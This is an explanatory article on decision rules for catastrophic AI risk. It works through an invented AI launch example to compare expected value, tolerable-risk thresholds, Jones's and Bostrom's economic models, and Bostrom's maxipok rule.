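# Decision rules for catastrophic AI risk: maxipok, precaution and expected value

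## The choice over advanced AI and what a decision rule adds

A decision rule is a procedure for choosing among options whose results are uncertain, based on their possible outcomes and, for some rules, the probabilities of those outcomes. Economists, philosophers and regulators have proposed many such rules, and the choice among them matters a great deal when the possible loss is enormous and the probabilities are poorly known. Advanced artificial intelligence is such a case. Many of the people who study or build it expect large benefits and also see some chance of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential for a good future.

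Suppose that two members of a government committee have to vote on whether a company may launch such a system. They care equally about humanity's survival, have read the same reports, and agree that the probability of catastrophe lies somewhere between 1% and 30%. One votes yes because she takes the middle of the range and judges the benefits worth the risk. The other votes no because nobody can rule out the top of the range. They disagree because they combine the same facts in different ways.

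*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers who responded favour slowing or stopping frontier development. This majority could arise because many respondents think disaster likely, or because many think it fairly unlikely but still refuse to run the risk.

### Options, states and outcomes

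Decision theory, the study of how to choose well given what one believes and wants, breaks a choice into options, states of the world and outcomes. The philosopher Richard Bradley illustrates these in the chapter *Decision Problems* with a person who has an appointment to keep. The options are to take the bus or walk. The states of the world are the features outside the person's control that determine what each option leads to, in this case whether traffic is heavy or light. The outcomes are what the person ends up with. Taking the bus means buying a ticket and arriving early in light traffic or very late in heavy traffic, while walking means arriving a little late in either case.

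This layout comes from the statistician Leonard Savage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains that the layout is meant to separate people's beliefs, which are about states, from their desires, which are about outcomes.

Probabilities measure the beliefs, and utilities measure the desires by assigning a number to how good each outcome is. Assigning these numbers takes more than a ranking of the outcomes. A traveller may prefer Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, but this ranking doesn't show whether Bangkok is nearly as good as Cardiff or barely better than Amsterdam. To find out, one can ask what chance of Cardiff would make a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam exactly as attractive to the traveller as a certain trip to Bangkok. If the answer is three quarters, Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. Only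 relative distances on this scale are meaningful. Its zero point is as arbitrary as the zero on a thermometer, so a utility of 0 doesn't mean that an outcome is unimportant.

Bradley gives the bus a utility of 3 in light traffic and 0 in heavy traffic, and walking a utility of 1 in both. If light and heavy traffic are equally likely, the expected value of the bus (the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability) is 1.5. Walking has an expected value of 1, so someone who maximizes expected value takes the bus.

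### Beliefs, values and the rule

Another person could accept all of those numbers and still walk, because the bus might leave her with 0 and walking can't leave her with less than 1. She agrees about the traffic and about how bad it is to be late, and differs only in her decision rule.

In *Great Expectations. Part II*, the computer scientists Chu and Halpern define a decision rule as a function that takes a person's tastes and, for most rules, her beliefs, and returns a ranking of the options. Some rules, such as maximin and minimax regret, don't use beliefs about how probable the outcomes are. Maximin ranks each option by its worst outcome, and minimax regret ranks it by its largest shortfall from the best choice in hindsight. Chu and Halpern note that, in general, maximin, minimax regret and expected utility (expected value on a utility scale) give different recommendations from the same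 inputs.

Two people who disagree about launching an AI system may differ in their beliefs (one puts the probability of catastrophe at 2%, the other at 25%), in their values (one expects advanced AI to make a good future far better, the other only slightly), or in the rule they use to turn beliefs and values into a choice. The source of the disagreement matters because more safety testing can narrow a dispute about the probability but does little to resolve one about how to act when nobody can estimate that probability reliably.

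Not everyone accepts that the rule is a separate source of disagreement. On the standard view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as contested, beliefs and values completely determine a rational choice, because expected utility is the only rational way to combine them. This view rests mainly on a set of theorems. Savage proved that anyone whose preferences meet a short list of consistency conditions chooses as if she were maximising expected utility, for some set of probabilities and utilities. Critics attack these conditions, especially the one requiring a chooser who compares two options to ignore any state in which both lead to the same result. If the critics are right, the two committee members may both be rational. Some theorists also question whether the rule can be separated from values, since a dislike of gambles can be included in either.

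### Why the probability counts as deeply uncertain

A roulette player faces risk in the technical sense, because she knows the probability of every result. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished such cases from those in which nobody can measure the probabilities. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) defines the second kind as cases where people can list the possible outcomes but can't assign probabilities to them. Other writers call this deep uncertainty, a term used here for probabilities that are unknown or disputed.

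Sunstein uses the term "bounded uncertainty" for cases between the extremes, where people know that a probability falls within a range but know nothing about where in the range it falls. A range from 1.99% to 2% is practically a known risk, while people who have only a range from 1% to 99% know almost nothing about the probability.

Sunstein gives several reasons why nobody may be able to assign a probability to an event. The event may be unique, or it may depend on parts of a system that interact in ways nobody can predict, or on more factors than anyone can identify in advance. All of these reasons plausibly apply to a catastrophe from advanced AI. Sunstein uses AI as an example himself, asking rhetorically whether the right probability of horrific harm within fifty years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%.

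*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) makes the fullest case for treating these probabilities as unreliable. It examines the ways a forecaster could justify a number. An insurer can count past accidents among similar drivers, but no set of past events resembles extinction by AI. An astronomer can estimate the danger from large asteroids by combining physics with the record of small impacts, but no comparable theory exists for the behaviour of future AI systems or the governments that oversee them. That leaves personal judgement, which a good track record might support.

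Track records are little help in judging forecasts of rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never goes below 1%, so she can greatly overstate remote dangers. Under a common scoring method, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance that the first forecaster gets the better score.

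Estimates of the probability of extinction from AI vary widely. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022, the median AI expert put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median for forecasters with strong general records was 0.38%. Participants spent months trying to persuade one another, with money on offer for success, but few changed their minds. The two groups were much closer on a far less extreme event, one driven by AI that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. In the Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, based on a survey in May and June 2026, the median expert gave such an event a 62% probability, and the median forecaster with a strong record gave it 70%.

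Individual researchers' estimates vary even more widely. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists guesses from 0% (Yann LeCun) to almost 100% (Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy), with Geoffrey Hinton at about 50%. In September 2026 Hinton told the BBC that "nobody knows how to estimate it" but that 10% within a decade was not unreasonable, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. His two figures need not conflict, since the 50% has no ten-year limit, but such numbers may be answers to different questions. Evan Hubinger, who works on aligning AI systems with human values at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

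Large surveys have this problem too. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its 2023 survey of AI researchers reports that three different wordings of the extinction question all produced medians of 5% or 10%, which suggests that small changes of phrasing matter little. But that agreement does not answer the objection of the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, who declined to take part and argues in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the questions as a whole promote the idea of an existential threat.

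Some of the disagreement among experts reflects a gap in information and could shrink. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that the experts least familiar with the main ideas of AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. This doesn't show which side has the better estimate, since people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about its dangers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) polled 272 experts and found that they "diverge sharply" on how probable catastrophic outcomes are. The study also found that misalignment (AI systems pursuing aims their makers did not intend) has no historical rates to calibrate a guess against, which is a deeper obstacle to agreement.

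One objection comes from Milton Friedman, who, following Savage, denied that there is any valid distinction between risk and uncertainty. He argued that people can always be treated as if they assigned a probability to every event, so whoever launches, or refuses to, reveals one. Sunstein replies that an observer could also work out probabilities from his two Labradors' choices, but that this gives nobody a reason to act on the dogs' numbers. He correctly shows that a number inferred from a choice needs no evidence behind it, but the committee must still vote. Molly Hickman, who works at the forecasting site Metaculus, makes a practical objection in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a response to Narayanan and Kapoor. She argues that probabilities for rare events can still inform policy. At the least, a stated number lets others see what a forecaster believes and hold her to it.

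### The running example

The rules are easier to compare when applied to the same decision. The launch decision below is invented, as are its numbers, which are not estimates of the real danger.

A government can allow the launch of an advanced AI system now, ban it for good, or allow it after a ten-year delay. Catastrophe has a value of 0, a good future without advanced AI has a value of 1, and a good future with it has a value of 1.25. If nobody ever builds the system, the probability of existential catastrophe from other causes, called the background risk, is 2%. A successful launch removes that risk. The probability that a launch now ends in catastrophe is p.

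| Option | Probability that the AI causes catastrophe | Background risk | Value if all goes well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | p: 1% to 30%, best estimate 15.5% | removed by a successful launch | 1.25 |
| Never build | none | 2% | 1 |
| Launch after ten years | 1% (range 0.1% to 2%) | 0.2% during the wait | 1.25 |

The values imply that the gain from advanced AI is a quarter of the difference between catastrophe and a good future. Adding 1 to each value and multiplying by 100 would turn 0, 1 and 1.25 into 100, 200 and 225 without changing how the options compare. But raising 1.25 to 10 would be a real change of values, and many people would want to make it.

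The best estimate of 15.5% is the midpoint of the range. A chooser gets this figure by treating every value between 1% and 30% as equally probable. Sunstein calls that kind of step "essentially arbitrary", since not knowing where p lies is no evidence that it is equally likely to lie anywhere. The example keeps both the range and the single figure because some rules need a range and others need a single figure.

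Savage's layout also requires states that the chooser does not control. For the first two options, two unknown facts are enough to define these states: whether the AI system is safe to launch now, and whether some other catastrophe would occur in a world without it.

| | AI safe, no other catastrophe ahead | AI safe, other catastrophe ahead | AI unsafe, no other catastrophe ahead | AI unsafe, other catastrophe ahead |
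|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Never build | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The delay adds two unknowns, whether the system is still dangerous after ten more years of work and whether another catastrophe strikes during the wait. The delay lowers the probability of an AI catastrophe and narrows its range, which fits Sunstein's remark that time can turn uncertainty into ordinary risk. He adds that waiting has drawbacks too, and here the drawback is the extra 0.2%.

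The example leaves out a good deal, including rival developers who might launch first and disasters that kill millions without ending humanity's prospects. Bradley advises framing a decision with the factors the choice is sensitive to, but stopping before the list becomes unusable. Rivals clearly matter to real decisions about AI, but leaving them out makes the effect of the rule easier to see.

A second version makes the length of the delay itself the choice. Here p depends on T, the number of years waited before launch:

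p(T) = 0.2 × e^(−0.1T)

The probability is 20% for an immediate launch, about 12% after five years, 7.4% after ten, 2.7% after twenty and 1% after thirty. It halves roughly every seven years, so each further year of waiting lowers it by less than the one before. The first year lowers it by 1.9 percentage points, and the twenty-first by less than 0.3. This version starts at 20%, whereas the main example has a best estimate of 15.5%, so their figures are not interchangeable.

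The rules can be compared by their tolerable risk, the highest probability of AI catastrophe, p, at which a rule still recommends launching. A rule's tolerable risk can differ depending on whether the alternative is never to build or to delay for ten years. In the example, where p ranges from 1% to 30%, a rule with a tolerable risk below 1% would reject a launch throughout the range, and one with a tolerable risk above 30% would accept it throughout. For a rule in between, the recommendation depends on how someone decides to treat the range. Maximin and minimax regret take no probabilities as input, so their recommendations do not change with p as long as catastrophe is possible but not certain. Each therefore either rejects a launch at any risk above zero or accepts it at any risk short of certainty.

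## Expected value: weighing catastrophe against benefits

A decision-maker who follows expected value treats no outcome as forbidden, so a large enough benefit can outweigh some risk of extinction. The risk she accepts depends on how good she expects success to be and on her alternatives to launching an AI system.

### The threshold in the running example

If nobody ever builds the system, humanity has a 98% chance of a future worth 1, so never building has an expected value of 0.98. An immediate launch leads to a future worth V with probability 1 − p and to catastrophe, worth 0, otherwise. Its expected value is (1 − p) × V, and launching is better than never building when

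(1 − p) × V > 0.98, which means p < 1 − 0.98/V.

In the example V is 1.25, which gives a tolerable risk of 21.6%. The committee member who relies on the best estimate of p, 15.5%, therefore votes to launch. Her colleague could use the same rule and vote no if he thought the top of the range, 30%, was right, since a launch would then be worth only 0.875.

The tolerable risk is very sensitive to V:

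| Value of success, V | Tolerable risk against never building |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 1.05 | 6.7% |
| 1.25 | 21.6% |
| 2 | 51% |
| 10 | 90.2% |

When V is 1, AI doesn't improve the future, and the chooser accepts a 2% chance of extinction only because a successful launch removes a background risk of the same size. When V is 10, she accepts a 90% chance of extinction.

If a ten-year delay is possible, these figures fall sharply. Humanity gets through the wait with probability 99.8% and then through the launch with probability 99%, or about 98.8% overall. An immediate launch is better only if p is below 1.2%. V does not affect this comparison because both options lead to the same good future. Even if the risk after ten years were 2%, the top of its range, the threshold would rise only to 2.2%. The benefits of advanced AI are therefore a reason not to ban it permanently, but they do little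 to support launching now rather than later, unless waiting itself causes large losses.

Two economic models estimate quantities that the example assumes. Charles Jones's model bears mostly on V, and Nick Bostrom's on what is lost by waiting.

### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much risk people should accept in exchange for much faster economic growth. In his first model, society decides how long to run a powerful AI system. Each year it runs, consumption per person (what people spend on goods and services) grows at a rate g, and everyone dies with probability δ. After T years, consumption has grown from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and the probability that humanity has survived is e^(−δT). To keep the model simple, Jones makes all the growth and danger arrive at once, so T measures how intensively society uses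 AI.

Expected utility is the probability of survival multiplied by the utility of consumption, u(c). One more year of AI costs δ × u(c), the chance of losing everything times what people would lose. It brings a gain of g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the extra utility that people get from one more unit of consumption. Society should stop when the cost equals the gain. Rearranging gives Jones's condition:

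v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c) = g/δ.

v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones estimates it from what Americans pay to reduce small risks of death, which implies about $10 million per life saved. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, that is about $250,000 a year. Consumption per person is about $40,000 a year, so v is roughly 6 today. Society should keep running the AI as long as v is below g/δ, the ratio of the growth rate to the yearly risk of catastrophe. Population size and the rate at which people discount the future cancel out because they scale the gains and losses equally.

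Jones sets the growth rate g at 10%, five times the long-run American rate, and tries yearly risks of 1% and 2%, which he calls "completely made up". He then varies γ (gamma), which measures how quickly the utility of extra consumption falls as people get richer. When γ is 1, utility is the logarithm of consumption plus a constant, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. A higher γ makes the utility function curve more sharply.

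| γ | Years of AI at 1% yearly risk | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction | Years of AI at 2% yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 40 | 55 times | 33% | 0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% | 0 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% | 0 |

At a yearly risk of 2%, g/δ is 5. The value of life, v, is already 6, so society should never switch the AI on, whatever the value of γ. At 1%, g/δ is 10, and society should run the AI until v reaches 10. With log utility, v rises with the logarithm of consumption, so consumption has to grow 55-fold for v to reach 10. With γ at 2, v rises linearly with consumption, and a 57% increase is enough.

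With log utility, the total extinction risk that society would accept falls steeply but continuously from 33% to zero as the yearly risk rises. At a yearly risk of 1.5%, society would run the AI for less than seven years and accept a total risk of about 10%. At 1.67%, it would not run the AI at all. Since nobody knows the yearly risk to within half a percentage point, we can't use the model to determine whether a person with log utility should accept a one in three chance of extinction or none.

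Curvature matters so much because, when γ is above 1, utility has a ceiling, however wealthy people become. With death at 0 and Jones's figures for γ = 2, utility today is 6 and the ceiling is 7. Infinite wealth could make a year of life at most a sixth better than it is now, while extinction would take away all of its value. With γ at 3, the ceiling is 6.5. People who already live comfortably have little to gain from more money, so Jones expects poorer people to be more willing to take the gamble than richer ones. Risk weighting is another way to model caution. It leaves the utilities unchanged and gives bad outcomes extra weight. Theorists also dispute whether curvature is part of a person's values or of her decision rule.

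### Longer lives and spending on safety

Growth may not be AI's main benefit. An AI that could speed up the economy fivefold might also cure cancer and heart disease, so Jones's second model includes death rates. In this model, society faces a one-time risk of extinction when it adopts AI. It should adopt AI if the risk is below 1 − U₀/U₁, where U₀ is total welfare without AI and U₁ is total welfare if AI succeeds. This is the running example's threshold with U₁/U₀ in place of V/0.98. Without AI, consumption grows at 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which implies a life expectancy of 100 years. Jones also considers a "singularity", in which AI makes consumption infinite immediately.

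| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (close to log utility) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

For people with γ at 2 or 3, infinite wealth barely raises the tolerable risk of extinction, while halving the death rate raises it to more than a quarter. Jones explains that longer life and extinction are "in the same units". Extra years of life don't lose their value the way a third phone does, and someone who expects to live 200 years instead of 100 can weigh that gain directly against the chance of dying now.

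Caring more about the distant future can make the chooser either more or less cautious. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, a lower discount rate cuts the tolerable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't change death rates, because more of the future is at stake. If AI halves death rates, the same change raises the tolerable risk from 30% to 91%, because all later generations would live longer too. Part of that increase comes from assuming a constant birth rate, which makes the population grow faster forever when mortality falls. But when Jones instead assumes a fixed number of births and no discounting, doubling life expectancy still justifies a risk of up to 50%.

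The calculation treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. Jones points out that many people see these as very different, and that accounting for the difference would lower the tolerable risks.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) adds a third option to accepting or refusing the danger, which is paying to make AI safer. If a life is worth $10 million, a person should be willing to pay $100,000 to remove a 1% risk of death. That amount is more than a year's GDP per person, or about 5% of GDP a year when spread over two decades. How much society should spend also depends on how well the spending works. Nobody knows that, so Jones ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn assumptions. The risk without any spending ranged from 0% to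 2%, and the share of it that money could remove ranged from none to all.

On average, the best level of spending was 8.1% of GDP. In a third of the simulations it was zero, either because the danger was small or because money did little to reduce it. These figures give no weight to future generations. Raising the top of the risk range from 2% to 10% increased the average to 20.7%. A risk below the tolerable level is therefore still worth reducing. Someone who would launch at 4% should pay a good deal to get the risk down to 2% first.

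### Waiting when people are dying

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) is more concerned with the harm done by delay. He compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and he argues that a successful superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths by reversing ageing. He considers only the interests of people alive now in this paper, so he treats extinction as bad only because it would kill them.

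Nick Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with banning it permanently. The average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. If launching has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which holds for any x below 97%. This limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year estimate. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

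The tolerable risk also falls if people value the distant future less than the present. At a discount rate of 3% a year, 1,400 years of expected life is worth about 33 years of life today, and 40 years is worth about 18, which lowers the tolerable risk from 97% to 44%.

Bostrom next allows a delay, during which safety research lowers the risk. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40, or 2.5%), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r the rate at which research reduces the risk. Expected life-years are highest if people launch as soon as the risk has fallen to

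(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

The timing version of the running example starts with a risk of 20%, which falls at 10% a year. Under the formula, the launch should happen when the risk reaches 19.4%, after 0.3 years. Waiting a year would reduce the risk by about 2 percentage points, a tenth of 20%. But a person has a 2.5% chance of dying during that year, and in 80% of cases the launch would have saved her, so waiting also adds about 2 percentage points to her chance of dying. The comparison gets worse with each further year, because that year removes a tenth of a smaller risk.

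Counting only people alive today also reverses the main example's preference for a ten-year delay. At the best estimate of the risk, 15.5%, an immediate launch gives the average person about 1,180 expected years of life. Waiting ten years to reduce the risk to 1% gives about 1,090, because more than a fifth of the people now alive would die during the wait. The highest risk at which launching immediately is better than waiting rises from 1.2% to about 22%. Both calculations use expected value but differ in what they count as valuable.

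Bostrom then adds features to the model one at a time. Discounting usually makes waiting more attractive, because it shrinks the prize of centuries of extra life. If life after a successful launch is also much better, impatience can work the other way. He also allows for concave utility, which here means that an extra ten years matters less to someone who already expects to live for centuries. Using his formulas and middle settings, the timing example comes out as follows:

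| What the chooser counts | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Every year of life equally | 0.3 years | 19.4% |
| Years discounted at 3% | 2.4 years | 15.7% |
| Discounted years, with life twice as good after launch | none | 20% |
| The same, with concave utility | 0.9 years | 18.2% |

Concave utility changes Bostrom's results little, whereas it changed Jones's dramatically. This is partly because Bostrom applies it to years of life and uses mild curvature (γ = 0.26), taken from studies of how people trade length of life against risk, while Jones applies a much stronger curve to consumption. Jones's results also support far less caution once AI can lengthen lives.

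Because a steady rate of safety progress is unrealistic, Bostrom divides progress into phases. Research moves at a moderate pace before anyone has a working system. Once one exists, researchers can test it directly and use it in their work, so he assumes a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, several slower years, and finally a long period in which little improves. In most of his scenarios, the best plan is to pause for a few months or a few years after the system becomes available. Sometimes it is also best to build the system sooner, since the most productive safety work happens once it exists. The pause should be shorter if the world becomes more dangerous in the meantime, and longer if medicine sharply reduces death rates without superintelligence.

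In Bostrom's last model, the decision to launch can depend on safety tests. The chooser initially believes the risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, so her average estimate is 50%. A system with risk r fails each test with probability r. Though this test is crude, a single pass at the starting levels would lower her average estimate to about 20%, because the most dangerous systems would almost certainly have failed. The best plan is then to launch early after repeated passes and wait after failures, rather than set a date in advance. He adds that tests are useful only if the people in charge will act on the results.

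### Who counts, and who agreed

Bostrom warns in *Optimal Timing* that the analysis doesn't support any particular policy on its own, partly because a badly run pause could do harm by pushing development into secret or military projects or by becoming permanent. Olle Häggström, a mathematician who writes about AI risk, finds these warnings inadequate. In *Full speed ahead!* he argues that Bostrom can present a reckless conclusion and then disown it as merely what follows from one moral view. Critics in an online discussion of Bostrom's paper made a similar complaint about the choice to ignore future people. Bostrom answered that he doesn't endorse this view as the whole truth, but that it may be part of a more plausible position and is worth working out by itself. He also noted that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on distant generations.

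That is a fair defence of studying the view, but it gives no reason to act on the results, which are also fragile. One critic recalculated Bostrom's model for people who would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. In the timing example, they would wait ten to eleven years instead of 0.3, and the risk at launch would fall from 19% to about 7%. This modest concern for future generations has a larger effect than any of the adjustments in Bostrom's own models.

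Häggström also objects that living people care about more than the length and quality of their lives. Many want their children to have descendants, or want humanity to continue. Bostrom does discuss concern for others, and suggests that it roughly cancels out, since the young care about their parents just as the old care about their grandchildren. But his argument covers only concern for people who already exist. Another of Häggström's objections is that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone takes such a risk. An expected value calculation can include consent only as part of an outcome's value, so a large enough benefit could outweigh it, which is what people who insist on consent want to prevent.

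Another critic built on Bostrom's remark that the risk can also be read as the expected share of the population that dies. He argued that the 97% threshold would then make it acceptable to kill 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when life expectancy goes up, and doesn't claim that such a risk is acceptable. He added that deliberately killing people in a lottery may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, and that the lottery would leave the survivors and the dead with very unequal lives. This reply counts against the charge that he endorses such a trade, but in making it he concedes that life expectancy leaves out considerations that could decide whether a risk is acceptable.

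Commenters also pointed out that death may not be the worst result, because an AI, or a small group of people who control one, could keep everyone else in permanent servitude. In the running example, catastrophe has a value of 0. If half of the catastrophes instead had a value of −1, as bad as a good future is good, the highest tolerable risk compared with never building would fall from 21.6% to 15.4%. That is just below the best estimate of the risk, 15.5%, so the chooser would no longer launch.

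### Unreliable probabilities and cost-benefit analysis

An expected value calculation needs a number for p, and the available estimates of AI risk are unreliable. The legal scholar Alasdair Phillips-Robins defends using numbers anyway in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (2022). He proposed changes to Circular A-4, the guidance American agencies follow when comparing a regulation's costs and benefits. He argues that deep uncertainty is an incoherent idea in practical policymaking, relying on Friedman's point that every choice reveals a probability.

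He supports this with the Dutch book argument, according to which people whose probabilities are inconsistent will accept bets that lose them money whatever happens. Suppose someone pays 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if an AI system is safe, and another 60 cents for one worth a dollar if it is unsafe. She has spent $1.20 and will get back only $1. To avoid such losses, she has to keep her probabilities consistent. But 2% and 25% are both consistent estimates of p (with 98% and 75% for safety), and the argument gives no reason to prefer either.

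How much the problem matters depends on the options. For a permanent ban, the threshold of 21.6% lies inside the range of 1% to 30%, so the committee needs an estimate good enough to tell whether p is above or below it. For a ten-year delay, the threshold is 1.2%, close to the bottom of the range, so someone who uses expected value can recommend the delay without knowing much about p, provided she counts more than the lives of people now alive. If she counts only those lives, the threshold is 22%, again in the middle of the range.

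Phillips-Robins doesn't want agencies to rely on numbers alone. Extreme risks often have fat tails, meaning that worse outcomes become less probable only slowly. Suppose each loss is ten times as large as the one before it but one-fifth as likely. Each step then adds twice as much to the expected loss as the last, and the total depends mostly on where the analyst stops counting. Some climate models the American government used left out extreme outcomes, he notes, and the Supreme Court has sometimes let agencies treat small, uncertain risks of disaster as zero. He recommends that agencies stop ignoring risks merely because they fall below an arbitrary probability. When a conclusion rests on a very small chance of a very large loss, he wants them to justify it in words as well as figures.

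### Tiny chances of vast value

The opposite mistake is to let a very small chance of an enormous outcome determine the whole decision. Häggström cites Bostrom's earlier claim that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. This requires a future with at least 10¹⁶ lives, since a reduction of one in a hundred million would then save at least 10⁸ of them on average. Häggström wrote that the thought of politicians taking this claim literally made him extremely uneasy.

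Philosophers call a decision rule fanatical if it always gives up a certain, ordinary good for a tiny chance of a large enough one. Expected value is fanatical whenever value has no upper limit. In the running example, it favors a launch over a ban even for someone 99% sure that the launch will end in catastrophe, provided V is above 98. At 99.9999%, V has to be above 980,000. In Jones's model with log utility, infinite consumption justifies any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and takes it as a reason to prefer a higher γ.

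A ceiling on utility removes the problem of fanaticism, but it also makes the chooser almost indifferent to further improvements once life is very good. The fanaticism objection applies less clearly to refusing a launch than to accepting a very high risk for a very large prize. A chooser who puts the probability of extinction between 1% and 30% doesn't need astronomical values to worry about it.

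In *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, the Oxford philosopher Hayden Wilkinson (2026) argues that if the future has no upper limit, three common moral assumptions may together leave every option without an expected value. The assumptions are that a life counts equally whenever it occurs, that the value of an outcome is the sum of the value of the lives in it, and that people should rank options by expected value.

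The Pasadena game shows how an option can lack an expected value. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the payoff depends on the number of tosses. It is 2 for one toss, −2 for two and 8/3 for three, with gains and losses continuing to alternate. Multiplied by their probabilities, these payoffs contribute 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on to the expected value. The positive terms alone add up to infinity, and the negative ones to minus infinity, so the total can be any number, depending on the order in which the terms are added. The game therefore has no expected value, and neither does any option that includes even a tiny chance of playing it.

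Wilkinson argues that humanity's future may behave like this game. If civilisation spreads to distant galaxies, the expansion of the universe will eventually cut its settlements off from one another, so no single disaster could destroy them all. Each settlement may found new ones or die out, and nobody knows whether life in them would be good or bad on average. In his model, the probability of a future falls so slowly as its size increases that the good and the bad possibilities, weighted by probability, each add up to infinity.

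One reply is that physics may not allow settlements to multiply forever. Wilkinson answers that people don't know whether it does, and that any probability above zero for his model leaves the expected value undefined. If he is right, someone who uses expected value alone can't say whether reducing extinction risk is better than doing nothing, or even that two identical options are equally good.

A chooser can avoid this difficulty by discounting future lives, or by counting only the living, as Bostrom's paper does. She could also use a utility function that flattens out for extremely good and bad futures, so that the enormous values no longer dominate. Wilkinson considers this last solution but doesn't adopt it. He thinks a stronger version of expected value theory can compare such options and keep all three moral assumptions. The running example avoids the difficulty only because its good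 futures have the fixed values 1 and 1.25. A chooser who replaced those numbers with her full uncertainty about the distant future would need a theory like his, or a limit on value, before she could calculate a tolerable risk.

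## Maxipok: maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe

Nick Bostrom's maxipok rule, set out in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), is to "maximize the probability of an 'OK outcome'", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Someone who follows the rule compares her options by that probability alone. She doesn't ask how good the OK outcomes are, so she doesn't have to put a value on the distant future.

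### The argument from the size of the future

Bostrom's argument for maxipok is itself an expected value calculation. He begins with three outcomes that the philosopher Derek Parfit compared: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit believed that most people see the biggest difference between peace and the war with survivors. He thought the difference between the two wars was much bigger, because Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. If anyone survives, nearly all of human history may still lie ahead.

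Bostrom then estimates how much human life the future could hold. If Earth can support a billion people for a billion years, and each lives for about a century, the total is 10¹⁶ lives. This is his most cautious figure, and it underlies the claim that made Häggström uneasy. If people also settle other star systems, he estimates at least 10³⁴ years of human life.

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) calculated that every second of delay in settling our supercluster of galaxies loses more than ten trillion potential lives, yet he concluded that safety matters far more than speed. This is because galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays that people can influence last for years or decades. If the future lasts at least a billion years, raising the chance of reaching it by one percentage point is worth at least 10 million years of delay. In the timing version of the running example,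 the first year of waiting lowers the risk by 1.9 percentage points, which at that rate would be worth at least 19 million years of delay.

The last step in the argument for maxipok assumes that every OK future is worth roughly the same enormous amount. The expected value of an option is then that amount multiplied by the probability that the outcome is OK, so the option with the highest probability of an OK outcome also has the highest expected value, whatever that amount is. The step fails if some OK futures are worth much more than others.

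The argument also assumes that the value of lives adds up and doesn't depend on when people live. Bostrom thinks the conclusion still holds if both assumptions are relaxed somewhat, but it does require giving future people some weight. For someone who cares only about people alive now, extinction is a disaster on roughly the scale of world poverty or disease, and she has to weigh it against deaths from old age, as in Bostrom's 2026 paper.

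Bostrom considered maxipok "a rule of thumb or a prima facie suggestion" at best, because people have moral aims besides preventing existential catastrophe. He offered it to people acting out of impersonal concern for humanity, mainly to help them decide where their limited efforts would do the most good. A government deciding on an AI launch also has duties to its current citizens, so it has reasons to depart from maxipok that an impartial philanthropist lacks.

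### What maxipok tolerates

In the running example, maxipok and expected value rank the options differently:

| Option | Probability of an OK outcome | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Launch now, at the best estimate of 15.5% | 84.5% | 1.056 |
| Never build | 98% | 0.98 |
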